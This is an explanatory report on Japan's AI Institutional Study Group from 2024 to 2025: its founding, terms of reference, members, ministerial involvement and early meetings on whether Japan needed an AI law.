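# Japan's AI Institutional Study Group: founding, mandate, members and meetings, 2024 to 2025

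## How Japan came to ask whether it needed an AI law, 2023 to June 2024

The AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) was a panel of 14 experts that advised the Japanese government on whether Japan needed AI legislation and, if so, what kind. It met seven times between 2 August 2024 and 4 February 2025. Its parent body was the AI Strategy Council, a group of eight outside experts formed in May 2023. The study group's interim report preceded the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's first statute on AI. "Institutional" in the group's name translates *seido*, which covers guidelines, standards and certification as well as laws, so the panel's question was broader than whether to pass a bill.

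Japanese governments often prepare policy through panels like these. Academics, lawyers and company heads give their opinions, civil servants draft most of the papers and run the secretariat, and the cabinet decides, often by approving a strategy that takes up the panel's advice. According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Council's first meeting, on 11 May 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida wanted the Council's work to follow this route, feeding into the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government's yearly plan for science and technology, and into the yearly economic policy guidelines.

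### The Council and its first answer

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 started the process. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) formed a project team on AI in February 2023, and by April the team was calling for a new national strategy. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the summary of its first AI white paper, argued that Japan should rethink its distance from Western regulation. The AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from the Cabinet Office and several ministries under Kishida's adviser Hideki Murai, first met on 24 April. The session covered precautions for using ChatGPT, examples of its use in ministries, and preparations for the G7, according to the AI Strategy Team's minutes (2023). Kishida announced a council of experts on 9 May, as Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The council met two days later, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the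 University of Tokyo.

Much of the debate that followed was about hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of statutes and the compulsory standards that go with them, while soft law consists of guidelines and voluntary standards, which carry no legal penalty.

According to the minutes of the first meeting, no member asked for an AI statute. One thought the choice between hard and soft law was unproductive, since well-made regulation can make business more predictable. Another wanted soft law wherever possible, in step with other countries. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the Council, developed the first view for the second meeting, on 26 May 2023. Okada's *法制度の観点を中心とした論点整理ペーパー* (2023), a paper on the legal issues, keeps hard law as an option but warns that rules in a fast-moving field quickly become outdated. The Council's minutes show that a member at the same meeting argued for minimal regulation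 because strict law would fail to stop misuse and would push it out of sight.

The members then stayed on for two hours without the ministers to settle the wording of the AI Strategy Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a tentative summary of the issues. They signed it as experts and offered it to officials as a reference. Matsuo's May 2024 slides, *生成AIの動向と日本の展望*, condensed the document's position on risk, which was that developers, providers and users should assess their own risks, and that a wider framework including government should follow where necessary.

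Japan therefore began with voluntary guidance. A year later, the AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on the approach to AI rules, explained the preference with three reasons: Japan, ageing and short of workers, was counting on AI; legislation would lag behind the technology; and detailed lists of duties might hold back innovation.

The guidance was the AI Guidelines for Business, a non-binding document that the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024 for companies that develop, provide or use AI. It sets out ten common principles, including safety, privacy, transparency and fair competition, and gives advice for each type of company. The Council approved version 1.0 on 19 April by circulating the papers, without a discussion (*第８回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2024). The ministries planned to keep revising the text, and version 1.1 came out in March 2025, according to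 CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank.

Some of the content came from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that Kishida proposed at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. It produced international guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should, for example, assess risks before release, share information about incidents and work on watermarks for AI-generated content. G7 digital and technology ministers endorsed the whole framework on 1 December 2023, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The framework left each country free to apply the code through legislation or self-regulation.

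Japan also founded an AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. According to AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, the institute surveys AI safety, examines evaluation methods and helps create standards. It does no research and development of its own.

### From voluntary codes to the question of law

By November 2023 the Council was asking how to make companies follow guidelines that the ministries had not yet finished. Its agenda for 7 November included an item on securing compliance with the Guidelines and similar codes of conduct. The Cabinet Office's proposal mentioned third-party certification and external audits. According to the minutes, members had mixed reactions to it.

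One member welcomed any scheme that made a company's governance visible but doubted how much an audit could prove. Companies holding Japan's existing privacy mark had still suffered incidents. Auditors can do only a limited amount about bias, and a system that keeps learning may soon differ from the one they examined. A certificate could therefore mislead people into thinking that somebody had vouched for the whole model. Another member said that the Japanese arms of foreign companies largely follow head office. This member wondered how far they would go on transparency and thought law might have a role there. A third saw the categories blurring, because businesses were linking one company's AI to another's and becoming providers without realizing it.

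Murai promised a prompt study. In a later paper, officials gave two reasons for it: voluntary discipline might not reduce risks enough, and healthy competition might require suitable regulation. Over the following months, the Cabinet Office looked at foreign law and at important fields including finance, transport and medicine.

The LDP went further while that study was under way. On 16 February 2024 its project team heard a proposal for a "basic law for promoting responsible AI" from a volunteer working group of four lawyers and a law professor. Okada was one of the five, and two others later joined the study group. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), dated 11 April, took up the idea. The project team wanted Japan to become the most "AI-friendly" country in the world, with voluntary action under the Guidelines as the foundation. But it asked the government to build the minimum necessary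 legal framework for AI models carrying extremely large risks, drawing on the working group's draft, and to define the framework's scope and duties after studying developments abroad. It also recommended checking whether existing laws on medicine, finance and self-driving cars needed revision.

The main development abroad was the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, requires high-risk systems to undergo risk assessment and meet standards, and requires disclosure in certain other cases. It also sets transparency duties for general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose systemic risk. The Strategy Team cited a threshold of 10^25 computing operations for that category. Breaches can bring heavy fines. The United States had relied mainly on voluntary commitments by large developers, but an executive order of October 2023 also required reports from companies developing very large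 models with both civilian and military uses. The provisional threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models using biological sequence data.

The Strategy Team compared Japan with the European Union and the United States. The EU was most concerned with rights and the United States with national security, but both were placing legal duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose models. Japan had laws that apply whether or not AI is involved, such as the penal code and the privacy act, but no hard law aimed at large or high-risk AI.

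### The Strategy Team's paper of May 2024

The Team presented its conclusions to the Council on 22 May 2024. It reasoned that AI's risks differ greatly between settings, so applying the same measures to every sector would sacrifice benefits for little gain. It said the government should first estimate the size of a risk, by field and type of use, and then match the response to it. The risks it listed included faulty medical devices, discrimination in hiring, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and, as some scholars had warned, AI escaping human control.

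The officials set out the arguments for and against hard law. Rules for the riskiest AI might reassure the public and so encourage people to use AI. They would also cost companies money, might scare some off, and would be hard to enforce online against developers who ignored them. The Team proposed using soft law as far as possible while considering what legal regulation was necessary for AI put to high-risk uses, or likely to lead to rights violations or crime. Anyone proposing hard law would have to show that it was necessary and fair. The case for hard law rested more on foreign precedent and foreseeable harm than on a record of injuries from AI in Japan, which may be why the Team rarely went further than "consider".

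It then distinguished developers from providers and users, and high-impact, high-risk AI from other AI. Under this approach, guidelines would be enough for low-risk AI, where many developers are start-ups or researchers.

High-impact developers, such as the makers of large foundation models, were the strongest candidates for a new law. Its purpose would be to protect life, liberty, property and basic rights. The Team doubted that size alone could determine which models the law covered, because a bigger model will not always be more capable, and suggested considering size together with use. The law would have to cover foreign companies serving Japan. The officials favoured "co-regulation", in which a statute would set the basic duties to manage risks and provide information, starting from the Hiroshima code, and government and industry would write the details together at a specialist body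 such as the AI Safety Institute. The details could then change without a new act of parliament.

High-impact providers and users looked different because existing law already covered many of them. The riskiest medical devices need the health minister's approval whether or not they use AI, and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. Self-driving cars must meet safety standards under the road vehicle law. In hiring, the Team described companies that screen video interviews with AI but have a person check every rejection. It found no plans to change the rules in such cases, since AI was only supporting human judgment. If AI came to replace that judgment, new rules would have to be considered. The Cabinet Office said it would survey the use of AI in critical infrastructure and report back.

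For AI that people were likely to misuse, the paper discussed action after the event. Authorities should investigate where harm had occurred or seemed probable, publish the findings and warn the public. Some people wanted authorities to have the power to order improvements and name offenders. The Information-technology Promotion Agency already investigates software security under statute and publishes countermeasures. The Team proposed examining a similar arrangement at the AI Safety Institute, with any legal backing it required.

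The Team called for several tools at once against false information: watermarks on AI output, records of origin for trustworthy content, and labels applied by online platforms. It also raised a possible duty to disclose deepfakes, as in the EU. Parliament had just passed a law requiring large platforms to respond faster to illegal and harmful posts and to be more open about how they do so. The Team proposed no new AI statute on intellectual property, relying instead on two other government panels, one on copyright and one on intellectual property more broadly, whose approach combined existing law with technology and contracts. The issue is difficult partly because artists' complaints often concern style or voice, which intellectual property law does not directly protect.

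### The Council's reaction and the cabinet's decision

When the Council met on 22 May 2024, Sanae Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, told members that the EU had completed its AI Act the day before. The minutes show general agreement with the paper and no outright objection, though the meeting lasted only 40 minutes and also covered AI strategy as a whole. One member expected the plan to be criticised and said people were talking past each other because nobody had defined "high risk" or settled which kind of regulation would suit it. Others wanted incentives alongside soft law, or thought it wrong to leave businesses in a legal grey area. Murai, by then deputy chief cabinet secretary, closed by promising to keep examining the rules and to hear from scholars, businesses and users.

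The cabinet took this up on 4 June 2024, when it approved the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024. The strategy's AI chapter, which the Cabinet Office later reproduced as *統合イノベーション戦略 2024 AI パート 抜粋* (2024), keeps voluntary action under the Guidelines as the basis of Japanese policy. The government undertook to "examine what form the rules should take" in light of AI's risks and international trends in soft and hard law. A new body under the Council, provisionally called the AI Institutional Study Group, would begin that work the same summer.

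## The decision of July 2024 and the terms of reference

The AI Strategy Council created the study group on 19 July 2024, about six weeks after the cabinet approved the strategy that called for one. The minutes of the council's tenth meeting, *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), show that its eight members handled the matter by circulating papers instead of gathering. It was the only item on the agenda, and they adopted the draft unchanged. The minutes describe the decision in a single sentence, so they do not show whether any member questioned the terms or the list of names.

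Deciding by circulated papers was not unusual. The Council had approved the AI Guidelines for Business the same way in April. Its predecessor, which then had three members, also used circulated papers to set up a panel on a new AI strategy in September 2021, according to that council's minutes. The larger choices had already been made in the Strategy Team's May paper and the cabinet's strategy. The July decision set the group's name, its members and some rules of procedure.

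### The six clauses

The founding document consists of six short clauses and an annex. Clause 1 states that the group's purpose is to examine what form AI *seido* (institutional arrangements) should take. It names the cabinet's strategy as the basis for the group and the May paper as the starting point for its work. It cites no statute, so the government could set up the group quickly without parliament, but the group had no legal authority over companies or ministries.

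Clause 2 leaves membership to the annex, which names a chair, a deputy chair and 12 others, with their posts. There are no criteria for choosing members, no terms of office and no procedure for replacing anyone. Keeping the names on a separate sheet makes them easy to change. The roster attached to the 2021 panel's terms of reference, for example, has a revision date ten weeks after that panel's founding.

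Under clauses 3 and 4, the group meets in private as a rule, and the chair then publishes the content of its discussions through minutes or other suitable means. The chair may withhold all or part of the record if publication seems inappropriate. The text gives no grounds for withholding and sets no deadline for the minutes.

In practice the group published summaries, not transcripts. The minutes of the AI Institutional Study Group (2024) for its fourth meeting, on 12 September, list the people who attended, including Eunice Huang from the AI policy department of Google Asia Pacific. The record of the first meeting, the Council and study group's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), covers the ministers' session and the discussion that members held alone afterwards. It names the ministers and the chair as speakers but lists everyone else's remarks without names, so readers cannot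 tell who made them. This matters because the panel included employees of Fujitsu, NEC and the telecoms company NTT.

Clause 5 makes the Cabinet Office the secretariat, with the cooperation of "relevant administrative organs". The Japanese word for the secretariat's job, *shomu*, means general administrative work, but a secretariat of this kind usually also writes the papers that members discuss. The phrase about other organs, which was not in the 2021 terms, gave the ministries a formal basis for taking part in the work.

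Clause 6 leaves everything else about running the group to the chair. The 2021 terms had explicitly instructed the chair to call and preside over meetings, and allowed the chair to invite outsiders to give their opinions or to open a meeting to the public. The 2024 text omits these provisions, but it seems unlikely that anyone meant to take those powers away, since clause 6 is broad enough to cover them and the group later questioned companies.

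The terms of reference set no deadline or end date and do not ask for a report. They include no voting rule or quorum, so members had no formal way to settle a disagreement or record a dissent. The chair could invite witnesses, but nobody could make them testify or hand over documents, so the group depended on what companies chose to tell it about their models. The government had no duty to follow the group's advice or reply to it.

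The document also does not define AI or exclude any subject. In practice, other parts of the government kept responsibility for two large subjects. According to the introduction to the interim report, the ministries concerned were examining how intellectual property law applies to AI, and the security ministries were separately studying the use of AI for national security.

### The chain of command

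The study group was the lowest of four levels. It came under the AI Strategic Council, which came under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a committee of ministers under the cabinet. Most of this structure is described in a footnote to *Overviews of Interim Report*, the official English summary by the AI Strategic Council and the AI Institutional Study Group.

Like the study group, the Promotion Council has no statutory basis. A decision by the then prime minister in April 2021 gave it its present form and made it responsible for coordinating the government's top-level councils on science, digital policy, intellectual property, space and other fields. Under its founding text, the chair is the Chief Cabinet Secretary, who coordinates the cabinet's business and acts as its spokesman. The members are all the other ministers, so the council is almost the same as the cabinet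 without the prime minister.

The lower levels, the Council and the study group, overlapped. Yutaka Matsuo chaired both the study group and the Council that had created it. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the Council, attended the study group's September meeting, though he was not a member. The two bodies issued the interim report jointly, so the Council was not an independent check on the study group's conclusions.

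The Promotion Council took up the interim report on 21 February 2025, 17 days after its adoption, also by circulating papers. Its minutes record only that the ministers received a report on the document, and mention no discussion or vote. The ministers do not appear to have debated the recommendations as a body, and the formal process added little to the advice. Several of them had attended the joint meetings, however, and their officials had been involved throughout, so the lack of recorded debate does not mean they were indifferent.

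Officials drafted the AI bill separately, without waiting for the study group's report. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office's secretariat for science, technology and innovation prepared a paper explaining the planned bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills before the cabinet approves them. The bill already provided for general principles, a list of basic policies, a national strategy and a headquarters to carry it out, though the strategy and the headquarters did not yet have names. The group's draft interim report came out the following month. Officials had heard the group's discussions since August, so the timing does not prove that they had made up their minds without the experts.

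### What *seido* means

The group's Japanese name is *AI seido kenkyūkai*. *Kenkyūkai* is a common word for a panel that studies a question, and translators render it as either "study group" or "research group". *Seido* is harder to translate because it can mean a system, an institution or a framework of rules, and no single English word has the same range of meaning.

Official English translations of the group's name use "institutional" but differ on the rest. The English summary of the interim report uses "AI Institutional Study Group", while the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategy Council and Joint Meeting of AI Institutional Research Group* (2024) uses "AI Institutional Research Group". Jiji Press's English report on the first meeting called it a study group on "AI systems", which an English reader would probably take to mean software.

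The word is so broad that the group could have recommended better guidelines and a certification scheme, but no law, and still stayed within its terms of reference.

Clause 1 does not use *hōseido*, a narrower Japanese word for rules that rest on law. The May paper had repeatedly raised the question of legislation. The founding document did not single it out, but the politicians did at the first meeting.

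### What was added on 2 August

The study group first met on 2 August 2024, two weeks after its creation, in a 40-minute joint session with the Council at the prime minister's office. The science minister, Sanae Takaichi, opened it by saying that Europe and the United States were combining hard and soft law. She said Japan had responded quickly with guidelines but now needed to examine the matter, "including whether legislation is necessary".

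The wording was neutral, but the reasons given favoured legislation. Besides the foreign examples, Takaichi cited surveys in which most people in many countries, including Japan, wanted some kind of regulation. The minutes do not identify the surveys. The interim report later reproduced a survey by the consulting firm KPMG, which polled about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. In Japan, 77% thought AI needed regulation, which was average for the countries surveyed, but only 13% thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any of them. These figures suggest unease with the current rules, but they are weaker evidence that people wanted a new AI statute, since stricter enforcement or changes to existing laws might have satisfied many of them.

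Prime Minister Fumio Kishida spoke last and used almost the same wording as Takaichi. He told the members that the debate on what form the rules should take, including whether legislation was needed, was in effect starting that day, and that the world was watching what Japan would create. He then gave them four basic principles.

One of the four principles was that responding to risk had to go together with promoting innovation. Kishida explained this as keeping the Guidelines as the base and adding measures in proportion to the risk. This principle limited the options most, because a comprehensive statute on the EU model would have been hard to reconcile with a system built on voluntary guidelines.

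The rules also had to be flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business. Kishida did not say how to achieve this, but one possibility was the co-regulation that officials had favoured in the May paper.

Another principle was international interoperability, along with conformity to international guidelines such as those of the Hiroshima AI Process. The May paper explained interoperability as making clear any departures from international rules and the reasons for them. Japan's law could therefore differ from other countries' laws, and a company that complied with the rules in one country could work out what more it had to do in another.

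Finally, the government had to buy and use AI properly itself. Unlike the other principles, this one concerns the state's own conduct, which ministers can largely change without new legislation. Kishida argued for including it because the government's practice has a large effect on everyone else's. In a written statement for the same meeting, Akimasa Ishikawa, the state minister for digital affairs, reported that the Digital Agency was already preparing to revise the ministries' joint rules on using generative AI at work, with a target of autumn, and was working out which risks to watch for in procurement.

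All four principles had counterparts in the May paper, so Kishida was mostly giving a prime minister's authority to positions officials already held. The principles were not part of the terms of reference, and the Council's July decision did not bind the members to them, but the members adopted them. The interim report lists all four as the basic principles of the group's discussions, although Shigeru Ishiba was prime minister by the time of the draft, as Jiji Press reported in December.

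The secretariat had more specific ideas, according to *Toward safe and reliable AI* (2024), an article from the newspaper *The Science News* translated by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder. The secretariat said a new law might let the government collect and publish information about risks when a large developer's AI gives wrong answers although people widely trust it, or when someone discovers an AI that is malicious or promotes prejudice, even if its developer is small. The article also lists open questions, such as which activities to regulate, how strictly, and whether to act before or after harm occurs. This is a single press account, but it suggests that on the group's first day officials were already considering a law centred on collecting and publishing information, and that the law would not always depend on the developer's size.

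Jiji's Japanese report described the group's task even more narrowly, as examining legal regulation of companies that develop generative AI. The terms of reference mention neither generative AI nor developers.

According to JST's article, the participants also agreed at the meeting to compile an interim report in the autumn. In the minutes, the date comes from Matsuo, who promised to contribute as chair "towards the interim report in the autumn"; none of the ministers' recorded remarks give a date. The written terms set no deadline and left the running of the group to the chair, so the date could slip without anyone having to amend them. It slipped to 26 December.

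## The chair, the members and the ministries

The study group's 14 members were mostly academics, lawyers and people from industry, and none held a ministry post. The posts below come from the roster that the AI Strategy Council attached to its July 2024 decision. The last column gives each member's main background.

| Name | Post in July 2024 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | Professor of engineering, University of Tokyo | Engineering |
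| Akiko Murakami (deputy chair) | Executive director, AI Safety Institute | Engineering |
| Naoto Ikegai | Professor of law, Hitotsubashi University | Law |
| Ryutaro Okada | Executive director, Japan Deep Learning Association | Industry association |
| Koichiro Okamoto | Vice-chair, Software Association of Japan; president, Real Solutions | Industry association |
| Yuka Kakinuma | Deputy head of the consumer education institute at a national association of consumer advisers | Consumer protection |
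| Fumiko Kudo | Specially appointed associate professor, Osaka University centre on technology and society | Law |
| Keiji Tonomura | Lawyer, Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu | Law |
| Yuri Nakao | Principal researcher, Fujitsu's AI laboratory | Company |
| Miho Naganuma | Head of an international strategy working group at Keidanren, the business federation; senior professional, NEC | Industry association |
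| Yuko Harayama | Professor emerita, Tohoku University; head of the Tokyo expert centre of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | International body |
| Susumu Hirano | Professor and dean of global informatics, Chuo University | Law |
| Shinnosuke Fukuoka | Lawyer, Nishimura & Asahi | Law |
| Mihoko Matsubara | Chief cybersecurity strategist, NTT | Company |

Five of the 14 members come from law, three from industry associations, two from engineering, two from companies, one from consumer protection and one from an international body. The December roster has the same 14 names, with only Nakao's job title changed.

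Half the group had a direct tie to industry, more than sorting members by background suggests. Besides the five members from companies and associations, Matsuo headed an industry association, and Murakami was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan as well as head of the AI Safety Institute, according to an April 2024 roundtable published by the Japan Economic Foundation.

### What the members brought

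Among the lawyers, Tonomura and Fukuoka practised at large commercial firms, while Ikegai, Kudo and Hirano worked at universities. Two of the lawyers had helped draft the "basic law" proposed to the LDP, so not all of them started from a neutral position on legislation.

Hirano was the most critical of how companies were already using AI. For the December session, Hirano wrote a memorandum on software that judges people's character, ability or emotions, especially in hiring and education. In it, Hirano cited research that finds no scientific basis for reading emotions from faces, and asked whether Japanese recruiters using AI were complying with the equal employment law. Hirano also distrusted some of the usual remedies, arguing that asking applicants for consent, or having a person confirm the machine's decision, could simply legitimise a bad practice, and that an auditor who was not truly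 independent might give false assurance. Hirano mainly asked ministries to enforce existing law, which did not require a new AI statute.

Kudo approached the subject through basic rights and public administration. In a written opinion for the first meeting, Kudo asked whether existing rules adequately protected the rule of law, due process and fairness, and whether the ministries' separate studies had left some problems unexamined. Kudo suggested that any law on large models leave technical details to regulations and standards, since a very detailed statute might soon be useless. But parliament would still need to set the direction, so that officials remained democratically accountable. Kudo's December slides were about government purchasing. One example was Canada, where departments that automate administrative decisions must assess each system's impact on a four-level scale and take the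 precautions set for that level.

Harayama attended a round of talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention in April 2023 as an adviser to Japan's communications ministry. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, requires countries that join to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies for violations. The EU, the United States and Britain signed it on 5 September 2024. Harayama listed the signatories on a slide and wrote "Japan?" underneath.

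Naganuma presented the views of large companies. Keidanren surveyed interested members from 30 August to 11 September 2024, mainly about Kishida's four principles. According to Naganuma's slides, the companies wanted existing law and guidelines to be the baseline, with hard law only for risks these could not cover, considered industry by industry. They also wanted a say in designing the rules, and government purchasing that would support Japanese AI. Naganuma cautioned in the slides that the replies were not Keidanren's official position, but no other member's submission included a survey of the people affected.

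Kakinuma, the only member from a consumer organisation, was almost certainly the unnamed speaker who told the August meeting that consumer advisers were receiving many complaints about fake shopping sites and investment frauds advertised with AI on social media. The speaker wanted legal controls on fraud and some form of redress for victims. Matsubara was presumably the member who spoke about cyberattacks at the same meeting. That member cited the May arrest of a young person with no IT background on suspicion of making ransomware with generative AI, and argued that short-staffed defenders should use AI too.

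Nakao brought experience in corporate AI research, and Okamoto brought experience running a software company. Ryutaro Okada (not to be confused with Atsushi Okada, the Council's lawyer) submitted slides that only introduced the Japan Deep Learning Association. It was founded in 2017 to make Japanese industry more competitive through deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. It trains and certifies AI workers, and had 45 full corporate members in August 2024.

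### Overlapping posts

Matsuo was that association's president, so the study group's chair and one of its members led the same industry body. Matsuo was also the only person who sat on both the study group and the eight-member Council.

Matsuo was on good terms with the government whose policy the group was examining. At the first meeting, the chair said that the Kishida administration had kept making the best possible moves on AI. Some of that was courtesy, with the prime minister in the room, but Matsuo had also praised Japan's response at the April roundtable, placing the country between a strict EU and a United States focused on innovation. Murakami was more explicit at the roundtable, saying that in their personal opinion the ideal was "not a law, but rather guidelines", which the government could update as the technology changed. Murakami still wanted some limits, because companies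 and the public might be more afraid of AI if everything were allowed. Neither of the group's leaders advocated a strict statute at first, so they probably had not planned the later recommendation of a law from the start.

Murakami also had an institutional interest in the result, as head of the AI Safety Institute. The institute stood to gain work and authority under the May paper's proposals, on which Murakami was now advising as deputy chair. Ten ministries and agencies and five related public bodies already took part in the institute's work. This gave Murakami useful knowledge of what the state could test, but also made Murakami less of an outsider than the title of expert suggests.

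Other links ran through the communications ministry, which had set up Harayama's GPAI centre in July 2024. Hirano chaired the ministry's panel on AI governance and was vice-chair of its parent body, the Conference toward AI Network Society. That conference's chair, Osamu Sudo, worked in Hirano's faculty at Chuo University and was one of the study group's witnesses. Japan seems to have drawn on a fairly small circle of people for AI policy. These people could start work quickly because they knew the subject and each other, but they were less likely to question assumptions they had helped to form.

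### Who had no seat

No foreign AI developer was a member of the group, but it heard from Google, Microsoft Japan and Facebook Japan as witnesses. Some of the companies most likely to face new duties therefore did not help write the advice, though Japanese technology companies had employees in the group. Foreign companies had better access at the communications ministry. In March 2025 its conference, whose discussions feed into revisions of the Guidelines, included staff from Google and Microsoft. By November 2025 the governance panel under the conference also had members from Facebook Japan and Amazon Web Services.

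Trade unions had no seat either, although hiring was one of the May paper's main examples of high-risk use. Creators' organisations and civil liberties groups also had none. However, the Council included Yohei Sadoshima, who heads Cork, an agency for authors and manga artists. Other panels were dealing with copyright. Ken Akamatsu, a manga artist turned politician, attended two of the joint meetings as parliamentary vice-minister for education, but his written statements were about research and schools.

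The September witnesses did little to correct the balance. Eight of the ten worked for companies, and the other two were Sudo and an expert on technical standards, so none represented a union, creators or a civil liberties group. The AI Strategy Council's *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, the Japanese summary of the interim report, gives a total of 15 witnesses. They included Kentaro Torisawa of NICT, a public research institute for communications technology, who presented slides on the misuse of generative AI in August.

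Some members wanted the group to look beyond industry's views. The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes for 10 September, include a comment that industry's view was now fairly clear and that the group should turn to the perspectives of the general public and other countries. Two days later it heard from three American companies, but the other witnesses were Sudo, NTT and a Japanese bank group. At the end of that session a member said that the group had collected examples of responsible AI use and should also look for harm caused by less responsible developers and users. In December another member asked for civil society to be more involved, according to the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024).

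The roster can reasonably be defended because the government had asked for expert advice, not a negotiation between interest groups, and a panel of 14 cannot include everybody. Hirano also raised workers' concerns without belonging to a union, and Kudo and Harayama raised human rights, but all three spoke as individuals. Keidanren, representing business, could question its members and bring back their answers, while nobody on the panel could do the same for job applicants or illustrators.

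### How ministers and officials took part

The government's role is harder to trace than the members'. The rosters for July, September and December list no observers from ministries, and the minutes of the study group's own sessions on 10 September, 12 September and the morning of 26 December do not name any officials. The Council's first roster, from May 2023, has a separate list of government participants.

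Cabinet Office staff presented the draft interim report to the members on 26 December. It is unclear whether other ministries sent observers. Council members also sat in, and those who came are named: three besides Matsuo on 10 September, only Atsushi Okada on 12 September, and all seven in December.

Ministers took part openly in the three joint meetings. Kishida attended the first and Shigeru Ishiba the second. The senior politician at the third was Minoru Kiuchi, by then the science minister. The meetings lasted only 30 or 40 minutes, so most of the other ministers and deputies submitted written remarks. These came from the communications, economy and education ministries and the Digital Agency, and mostly described what each was already doing. For instance, the economy ministry wrote about computing power and support for developers, and the education ministry about research and AI in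 schools.

The communications ministry also used its statements to protect its own policy tools. In February 2025 its state minister, Masashi Adachi, wrote that the ministry would keep updating the Guidelines so that people in all sectors could still use them once a law was in place (Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025).

The health and transport ministries, which oversee medical devices, employment and self-driving cars, sent no statements to any of the three meetings, and the minutes do not name anyone from them. The May paper had proposed relying on existing law in those areas. The attendance lists end with "and others", so their officials may have been present, but the politicians who spoke for the government came mainly from ministries that promote AI or write general guidance on it. On 26 December a member complained that some ministries were active on AI and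 others much less so, and asked the Cabinet Office to lead the ministries in checking compliance. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) does not name the member, but the remark closely follows Hirano's memorandum.

### The conference of ministries

Ten minutes after that meeting ended, a wider group of officials, the conference of ministries on promoting AI strategy, met for the first time. The ministries had created it by agreement among themselves. According to its founding document, its purpose is to exchange information, coordinate and consider measures on AI research and use. Kiuchi chaired it, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, was its adviser.

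The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第1回）議事要旨* (2024) lists 30 ordinary members or their stand-ins, besides the chair, the adviser and four senior officials. The ministries of health, transport, justice, agriculture, foreign affairs and defence were there, along with the police, the competition and privacy regulators, and the financial and consumer agencies. This was a much broader range of government than the ministers' statements had represented.

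The conference met for half an hour. Kiuchi reported that the draft interim report was now public and that Ishiba had told him to move quickly on a bill. In the discussion, officials mainly wanted Japan to stay active in the Hiroshima AI Process and to apply the results at home. The secretariat said it would hurry to prepare the bill based on the draft. The minutes record no objections or requests for changes.

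The timing suggests that the conference was meant to help carry out the recommendations, not to review them. Ministries had probably raised any concerns about their own fields earlier and in private, since the Cabinet Office could hardly have written about medical devices or cars without consulting the ministries in charge.

The arrangement continued after the study group ended. The ministries amended their agreement in May 2025, and the new list of members includes the Children and Families Agency, which had not been at the first meeting. In September 2025 the government's new AI Strategy Headquarters set up a similar conference under a cabinet order, with a legal basis the earlier conference had lacked. Its members include the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator.

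## The seven meetings, August 2024 to February 2025

The study group met seven times in six months, including twice on the morning of 26 December 2024. Three meetings were joint sessions with the Council and ministers, and three were hearings of outside witnesses.

| Meeting | Date and length | Place | Study group members (of 14) | Council members (of 8) | Joint | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
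| 1 | 2 August 2024, 40 minutes | Prime Minister's Office | 14 | 6 | Yes | State of AI policy and institutional issues |
| 2 | 23 August 2024 | – | – | – | No | Hearing |
| 3 | 10 September 2024, 90 minutes | Central Government Building No. 8 | 14 | 4 | No | Hearing on AI risks and institutional responses |
| 4 | 12 September 2024, 140 minutes | Central Government Building No. 8 | 12 | 2 | No | Hearing on AI risks and institutional responses |
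| 5 | 26 December 2024, 60 minutes | Central Government Building No. 8 | 14 | 8 | No | Draft interim report |
| 6 | 26 December 2024, 30 minutes | Prime Minister's Office | 14 | 8 | Yes | Draft interim report |
| 7 | 4 February 2025, 30 minutes | Central Government Building No. 8 | 13 | 7 | Yes | Draft interim report after public consultation |

Matsuo counts in both attendance columns. Since the minutes leave members' remarks unnamed, two similar opinions may come from the same person.

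### First opinions, 2 August

According to the minutes of the first meeting, one member thought Japan should be sparing with new legislation for the time being, but suggested requiring developers of AI models to report regularly on how they managed risk, and to report serious incidents when they happened. The state would monitor these developers continuously. Companies that only provided or used AI would follow existing law, product standards and the Guidelines.

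In the members' discussion afterwards, one member made a similar case and explained why guidelines might not be enough. When this member told foreign companies that the Guidelines carried no penalty, their attention moved to another topic. The member said that the major companies did follow soft law, but that Japan might still need legal force to obtain information from them. The member also wanted rewards, such as certification or subsidies, for companies that made the effort to comply.

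Other members wanted less regulation. One favoured keeping it minimal, except for things like autonomous weapons, and pointed out that people can commit fraud and spread false information without AI. Another warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, developers would have no reason to work in Japan. This member suggested dealing with risks that nobody can yet predict, such as those of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human), through a law with an expiry date or a review clause. Japan's privacy act already has a review every three years.

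On the other side, one member wanted the group to identify where hard law was needed, and suggested powerful general-purpose systems and systems built for malicious purposes. This member also raised the possibility of a duty to accept outside audits. Another argued for a flexible legal foundation, even a small one, so that Japan could respond in time to an emergency.

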